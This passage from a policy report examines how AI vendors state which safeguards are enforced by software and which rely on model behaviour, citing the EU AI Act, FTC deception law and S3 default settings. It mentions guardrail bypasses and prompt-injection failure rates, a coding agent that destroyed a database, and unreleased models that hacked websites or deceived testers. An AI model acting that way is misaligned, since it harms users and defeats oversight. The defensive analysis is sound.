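| Anthropic | Instructions in CLAUDE.md | No | Not in the permissions documentation | No, Anthropic says they don't enforce anything |
| Anthropic | Denial of a whole tool | Yes | Not applicable | Presumably |
| Anthropic | Denial of a particular command | Yes, if the text matches | Not applicable | Presumably not, if the command is written differently |
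| Anthropic | Auto mode | The program applies a second model's decision | Yes, from 5.7% to 17% of dangerous actions missed, depending on the test | As an expected error that Anthropic tries to reduce |
| Cursor | Auto-review | The program applies a second model's decision, and the sandbox limits some commands | Not in *Run Modes* | As an expected error |
| Cursor | Allowlist | Yes, but Cursor calls it best-effort | Not applicable | Yes in 2025, despite the disclaimer |
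| Microsoft | Rule keeping Copilot from labelled emails | Yes | Not applicable | Yes, with an advisory and a fix |

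## How vendors should state their boundaries

The EU's AI Act makes AI vendors disclose a good deal about their products, and US deception law prohibits misleading claims about safety, but neither requires vendors to state which limits ordinary software enforces and which depend on the model's behaviour. A short standard statement could fill that gap, although Amazon's experience with cloud storage suggests that many customers also need safer default settings.

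### What the EU AI Act makes vendors disclose

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, amended to July 2026, vendors must provide documentation to companies that intend to build AI systems with their models. The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

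The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents of a vendor's documentation, such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, licence, and input and output formats. The two items closest to permissions require the vendor to describe how the model interacts with outside software and what technical means a company needs to integrate it. A vendor could cover both by explaining how the model requests a tool call, without mentioning that the model can't verify who is asking. A company might argue that nobody has a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing this. That seems a fair reading of Article 53, but the minimum list leaves it unclear whether vendors must disclose it.

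The Act also entitles regulators to more information than customers. The documentation a vendor keeps for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, must include the model's evaluation results. Annex XII doesn't require vendors to give customers those results, so a regulator could obtain a failure rate that the company building the clinic's assistant never sees.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model vendors to give the Annex XII documentation only to companies that integrate the model themselves. A clinic that builds its own assistant on a rented model would probably qualify, but one that buys a finished assistant would not. Vendors of open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

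These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office can now request information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission may also amend Annex XII as technology develops, so it could add an item on enforced limits without new legislation.

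Article 13 sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these systems must come with instructions that state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the vendor has tested and the deployer can expect. The instructions must also cover circumstances that could lower that level, risks from foreseeable misuse, human oversight and, where relevant, logs. This is much closer to what a deployer needs, but a vendor could still report that its assistant resisted 98% of prompt injections without saying whether the tool that fetches records checks the login.

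No vendor has to comply with Article 13 yet. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 13 probably won't cover Meta's support tool, PocketOS's coding agent, or a clinic assistant that only retrieves records and sends reminders.

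### When a safety claim is deceptive in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement that still guides its cases, the FTC (1983) set three conditions for deception. A company's claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead the customer, the customer must be acting reasonably, and the misleading point must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company actually deceived anyone.

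Suppose again that a vendor tells a clinic that "guardrails prevent the assistant from showing one patient's data to another". The clinic's manager could reasonably take this to mean that software checks permissions, while an engineer might take it to mean that the model is trained to refuse such requests. Under the 1983 test, if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. If the product relies only on a system prompt, the vendor could be liable even though it never mentioned permissions. The claim would almost certainly be material, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

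The FTC also considers a claim's intended audience. It would judge an advertisement for doctors by what doctors know, so vendors could probably leave more unsaid in documentation for security engineers than on a sales page for small clinics. Small print may not correct a misleading headline, since reasonable people may read only the headline. A vendor that calls a feature a hard boundary in a heading could therefore mislead readers even if it calls the feature best-effort in a later paragraph. The result in a real case would depend on the page's overall impression.

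A clinic is a business, not a private consumer, but the FTC has acted on behalf of business customers before. In January 2025 it announced a settlement with GoDaddy, which hosts websites for about five million customers, many of them small businesses. The agency alleged that GoDaddy had advertised reasonable security while failing to monitor its systems adequately or to separate shared hosting from less secure parts of its network. The proposed order bars GoDaddy from misrepresenting its security and requires an outside assessor to review that security every two years.

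A case from November 2024 concerns a product more like a guardrail filter. The FTC alleged that Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, had deceptively advertised that they would detect all weapons. One scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After school officials increased the sensitivity, the scanners had a "50% false alarm rate", according to the agency. This could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of all scans set off a false alarm. Deployers face the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms when they set a filter's threshold. The proposed settlement prohibits Evolv from misrepresenting its accuracy, false alarm rates or test results, but as announced it doesn't require the company to publish them. Both companies settled, so the FTC didn't have to prove its allegations at trial.

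A vendor that makes no claim about keeping patients' data apart is in a stronger legal position. The 1983 statement says some omissions are lawful even when the information would benefit customers, but an omission is deceptive when the missing fact is needed to keep a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from being misleading. Selling a product also implies it is fit for its purpose. A company that sells an assistant for patients' records, with no permission check and no warning, might therefore break the law without saying anything false. But proving this would require a case about a particular product, and that case wouldn't oblige other vendors to describe their checks.

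In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' output for undisclosed ideological ends, and took comments until 31 July. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* reports that the proposal would require more prominent disclosure the further a product departs from what users expect. By the same reasoning, a settings file called "permissions" that only gives a model instructions would need a very visible note saying so. However, the proposal deals with a different problem and creates no new legal duties.

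Little is publicly known about the FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. It began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), and a spokesperson confirmed it on 30 September (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, and Anthropic expects the inquiry might lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

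The FTC is asking for marketing material as well as records of safeguards, so it will be able to compare what the companies promised with what they built. That comparison would be a natural basis for a deception case. But Curi links the demands to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, not to customers who mistook a refusal for a permission check. As of early December, the agency doesn't appear to have accused either company of breaking the law.

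### Who must stop user A from reading user B's file?

Cloud companies publish shared-responsibility models, which divide security work between the company and its customers. In Microsoft's version for AI, the division depends on whether the customer rents computing infrastructure to run its own AI model, rents a platform to build an application on, or buys finished software such as Copilot. Microsoft has a separate shared-responsibility model for agents.

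Suppose a clinic builds an assistant on Microsoft's platform, and user A asks it for a file that belongs to user B. Microsoft's chart of the layers puts identity, access and data governance under "AI usage", and plugins and application design under "AI application". A customer who builds on the platform is responsible for securing both layers, so the clinic is responsible for blocking user A's request. This is the right division of responsibility, because only the clinic can change how its assistant fetches records.

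The answer is less clear for finished software. According to the chart, the customer still manages how people use the service and secures the data. But stopping user A involves four jobs, and the customer can't do all of them.

| Job | If the clinic builds the assistant | If the clinic buys a finished one |
|---|---|---|
| Identify user A | The clinic's login | The clinic's login, connected to the vendor's product |
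| Record who may read B's file | The clinic | The clinic, using the vendor's settings |
| Check each request against that record | The clinic's tool or database | The vendor's software |
| Repair the check if it fails | The clinic | The vendor |

After the Copilot fault of early 2026, a customer relying on the phrase "secures the data" might have blamed itself for the failure to protect labelled emails, although only Microsoft could fix the fault.

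A more serious weakness is that a company can accept responsibility for an area without any program performing the check. In design A, the clinic and the vendor could both say they had done their part while the assistant's account could still read every file. The clinic needs to know who is responsible for access and also which program will deny the request.

*Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong*, from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how, after such failures, the model's vendor blames the configuration, the cloud company blames the customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which its board approved in May, includes an appendix with examples of evidence to require from vendors. Questions about enforced limits would fit well there, because a buyer can insist on answers before signing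 a contract.

### What a boundary statement would contain

The form proposed here is this report's own synthesis of the cases and documents above, not an existing standard. For each safeguard in a product, the vendor would answer six questions:

1. What does the safeguard decide?
2. Where does it run?
3. Can the model's output override it?
4. How often does it fail, including under repeated attempts?
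5. What disables it?
6. Will the vendor fix a bypass as a flaw?

The first two answers show whether the safeguard checks a person's permissions or only reads text. In the third answer, the vendor should count the output of every model involved, including any second model that can approve running a command outside a sandbox.

The fourth question needs a test in which the attacker learns from failure. Suppose a vendor writes 200 scenarios in which a customer tries to get a discount that the shop doesn't offer. Testers get up to 100 tries at each scenario and change their approach as they go. They succeed in 3 scenarios on the first try (1.5%), in 22 within 10 tries (11%) and in 58 within 100 (29%). If every try had an independent 1.5% chance of success, the share after 100 tries would be

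1 − 0.985^100 ≈ 78%.

In this invented test, a customer relying on the single-try figure would expect far too many failures, because some scenarios resist nearly every approach. The same customer would expect too few from a safeguard that leaks little until an attacker finds the right wording. The vendor should therefore publish all three measured figures and the share of harmless requests the safeguard blocks. Such a rate makes little sense for a permission check in ordinary software, so there the vendor should list its tests and any known faults.

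For the fifth answer, the vendor has to look for switches that turn the safeguard off and for routes around it, such as the API that bypassed Railway's 48-hour wait. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a customer's own examples, can weaken its refusals even when the examples are harmless. Updating a model can also change how well it follows instructions.

The customer learns from the sixth answer what to expect after a failure. A vendor that promises to treat a bypass as a flaw and fix it should also promise to list the affected versions. If the vendor only promises to retrain the model, the customer should assume that a differently worded attempt may succeed.

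The table shows the form filled in for an invented product, a support agent that can look up orders and offer discounts for online shops. All the figures are made up.

| Question | Order lookup | Filter on replies | Instruction about discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it decide? | Whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer | Whether a reply resembles abuse | Which discounts the agent should offer |
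| Where does it run? | In the tool that fetches orders | In a separate model that reads each reply | Nowhere by itself; the agent's model reads it |
| Can a model's output override it? | No | Yes, if the filter model misjudges the reply | Yes |
| How often does it fail? | No rate; the vendor tests 40 requests for other customers' orders before each release and has no known faults | In 3% of scenarios after 1 try and 18% after 100; blocks 0.5% of harmless replies | In 1.5% of scenarios after 1 try, 11% after 10 and 29% after 100 |
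| What disables it? | The telephone-order interface, which accepts an order number without a login | A setting that shows replies while the agent is still writing them | Editing the prompt, fine-tuning the model or replacing it |
| Will a bypass count as a flaw? | Yes, with a fix and a notice to customers | No, but the vendor will use it in retraining | No; the shop should limit discounts in its checkout software |

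A shop owner who read this would know to set a maximum discount in the checkout software. The owner would also see that the telephone interface lets anyone with an order number read the order, and could close the interface or add a login. The owner could make both decisions without knowing how language models work.

The statement would need a date and a version number, and it could cover only what the vendor supplies. The company that makes the underlying model can describe the model's refusals but not the shop's order tool. If the shop adds its own tool, such as one that searches all past emails, the shop has to answer the same questions about that tool.

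A one-line statement of what PocketOS's token allowed could have saved the company's database, if Jer Crane had read it. Meta had no outside deployer to inform, but an engineer required to write down which program compared the email address with the account might have discovered that no program did.

### Why vendors rarely publish failure rates

Anthropic published miss rates for auto mode, but most of the vendor documents described earlier contain none. Vendors seldom explain why, though some of the likely reasons are legitimate.

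Published failure rates depend heavily on the test, as Anthropic's did, and a customer comparing products might prefer a competitor that had published none. A common test would make comparison fairer. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission set common methods for measuring some items in the documentation regulators receive, such as energy use, but not failure rates.

Legal risk may also discourage vendors from publishing exact figures. Such a figure is an express claim that can become false when the vendor updates the model. A vague boast that ordinary customers don't take seriously can be safer under deception law, because the FTC generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration. A vendor can reduce the risk by giving the date, the model and the test along with the figure, as Anthropic did for much of its data.

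Vendors may worry that publishing test results would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold working attacks, but a weak one for withholding the overall rate at which attacks succeed. An attacker can usually learn this by trying the product, whereas a small clinic lacks the time and skill to run hundreds of attempts. Testing is also expensive for small vendors. They could quote figures from the company that made their model, but those figures wouldn't cover their own prompts and tools.

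Vendors can answer the other five questions without a large testing programme, and those answers are enough to decide whether a safeguard can serve as an access control. Once a vendor says that the model's output can override an instruction, the clinic knows not to rely on that instruction to protect medical records, whether the failure rate is 1% or 10%. The rate is useful for choosing between filters, or for deciding how many abusive replies a shop can tolerate.

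### Amazon's storage buckets

Even a clear statement protects only people who read it and act on it. Most of the independent developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed rarely looked at formal documents before connecting a service. Amazon faced a similar problem with its Simple Storage Service (S3), which keeps customers' files in containers called buckets.

Amazon's storage buckets have always been private when created, but their owners could open them to the public, and many did by mistake. One option gave access to "authenticated users". Some customers apparently took this to mean their own staff, but it meant anybody with an Amazon cloud account, which almost anyone could open. In 2017 security researchers found exposed buckets containing records on nearly 200 million US voters and on millions of customers of the telephone company Verizon. A bucket belonging to the publisher Dow Jones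 had the "authenticated users" setting.

Under Amazon's shared-responsibility model, the company was responsible for securing the cloud and customers for securing what they put in it, so customers were responsible for the permissions on their storage buckets. Amazon's documentation explained the settings, and in 2017 the company emailed owners of public buckets and labelled those buckets conspicuously in its web console. In 2018 it introduced Block Public Access, a setting that keeps a bucket closed to the public even if another setting would open it.

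In December 2022 Amazon announced that it would switch this block on for all new buckets from April 2023. The web console already did this by default, so the change extended the protection to buckets that customers created with programs and scripts. API deletions at Railway had similarly lacked a precaution that people using the website received.

Amazon's warnings presumably prevented some leaks, but the company still made the safe setting the default. It is hard to say how many leaks the new default has prevented, because existing buckets kept their old settings and many customers had already adopted the block themselves. The case supports changing defaults mainly because the mechanism is simple. A new bucket stays closed even if the customer reads nothing or makes a mistake with another setting.

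An AI agent's permissions are harder to set in advance than a storage bucket's. Amazon's software can check whether a bucket is public without any information about the customer's business, but how much access an agent needs depends on its job. Still, some safe starting settings would suit most products. By default, a records tool could take the user's identity from the login session, and a new API token could lack permission to delete anything.

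Blocking public access also doesn't stop someone who uses a valid credential with too many permissions. In 2019 an intruder obtained credentials from a Capital One system and copied data on about 100 million people from the bank's private storage buckets. PocketOS's database had the same weakness. A company that copied Amazon's default but didn't narrow its agents' permissions would not address the larger danger for AI systems.

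### What safe defaults cost

Amazon's change could break scripts that created a bucket and then made it public. Companies that host public websites from S3 had to add a step. Amazon limited the disruption by giving about four months' notice and leaving existing buckets alone, but this meant the change didn't fix buckets already exposed by mistake.

With agents, the drawbacks would appear sooner and more often. Suppose the clinic's assistant starts with access only to the logged-in patient's file, and 3% of its 2,000 daily conversations involve a legitimate request that the permission table doesn't yet allow, such as a daughter asking about her father's appointment. If staff spend two minutes on each, the clinic loses two hours of staff time a day, though this should shrink as they add entries to the table. A clinic would probably accept that loss to avoid the roughly six wrongful disclosures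 a month in the earlier example, which assumed a 1% miss rate, but a restaurant whose assistant handles only bookings might not.

Narrow default access can cost the vendor money too. A new customer whose agent fails on its first task may call support or switch to a competitor whose product seems to work immediately. Most of the benefit of a narrow default goes to patients and shoppers who never chose the vendor. This gives vendors a reason to start with broad access and publish a warning, even when they know a narrower default would prevent more harm.

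Strict defaults can also lead people to grant too much access. A developer who keeps getting permission errors may give the agent an administrator's account, which leaves it with more access than a moderate default would have. Vendors can make this less likely by letting people grant one missing permission at a time. Amazon's default similarly lets a company that needs a public website open one bucket and keep public access blocked on the others.
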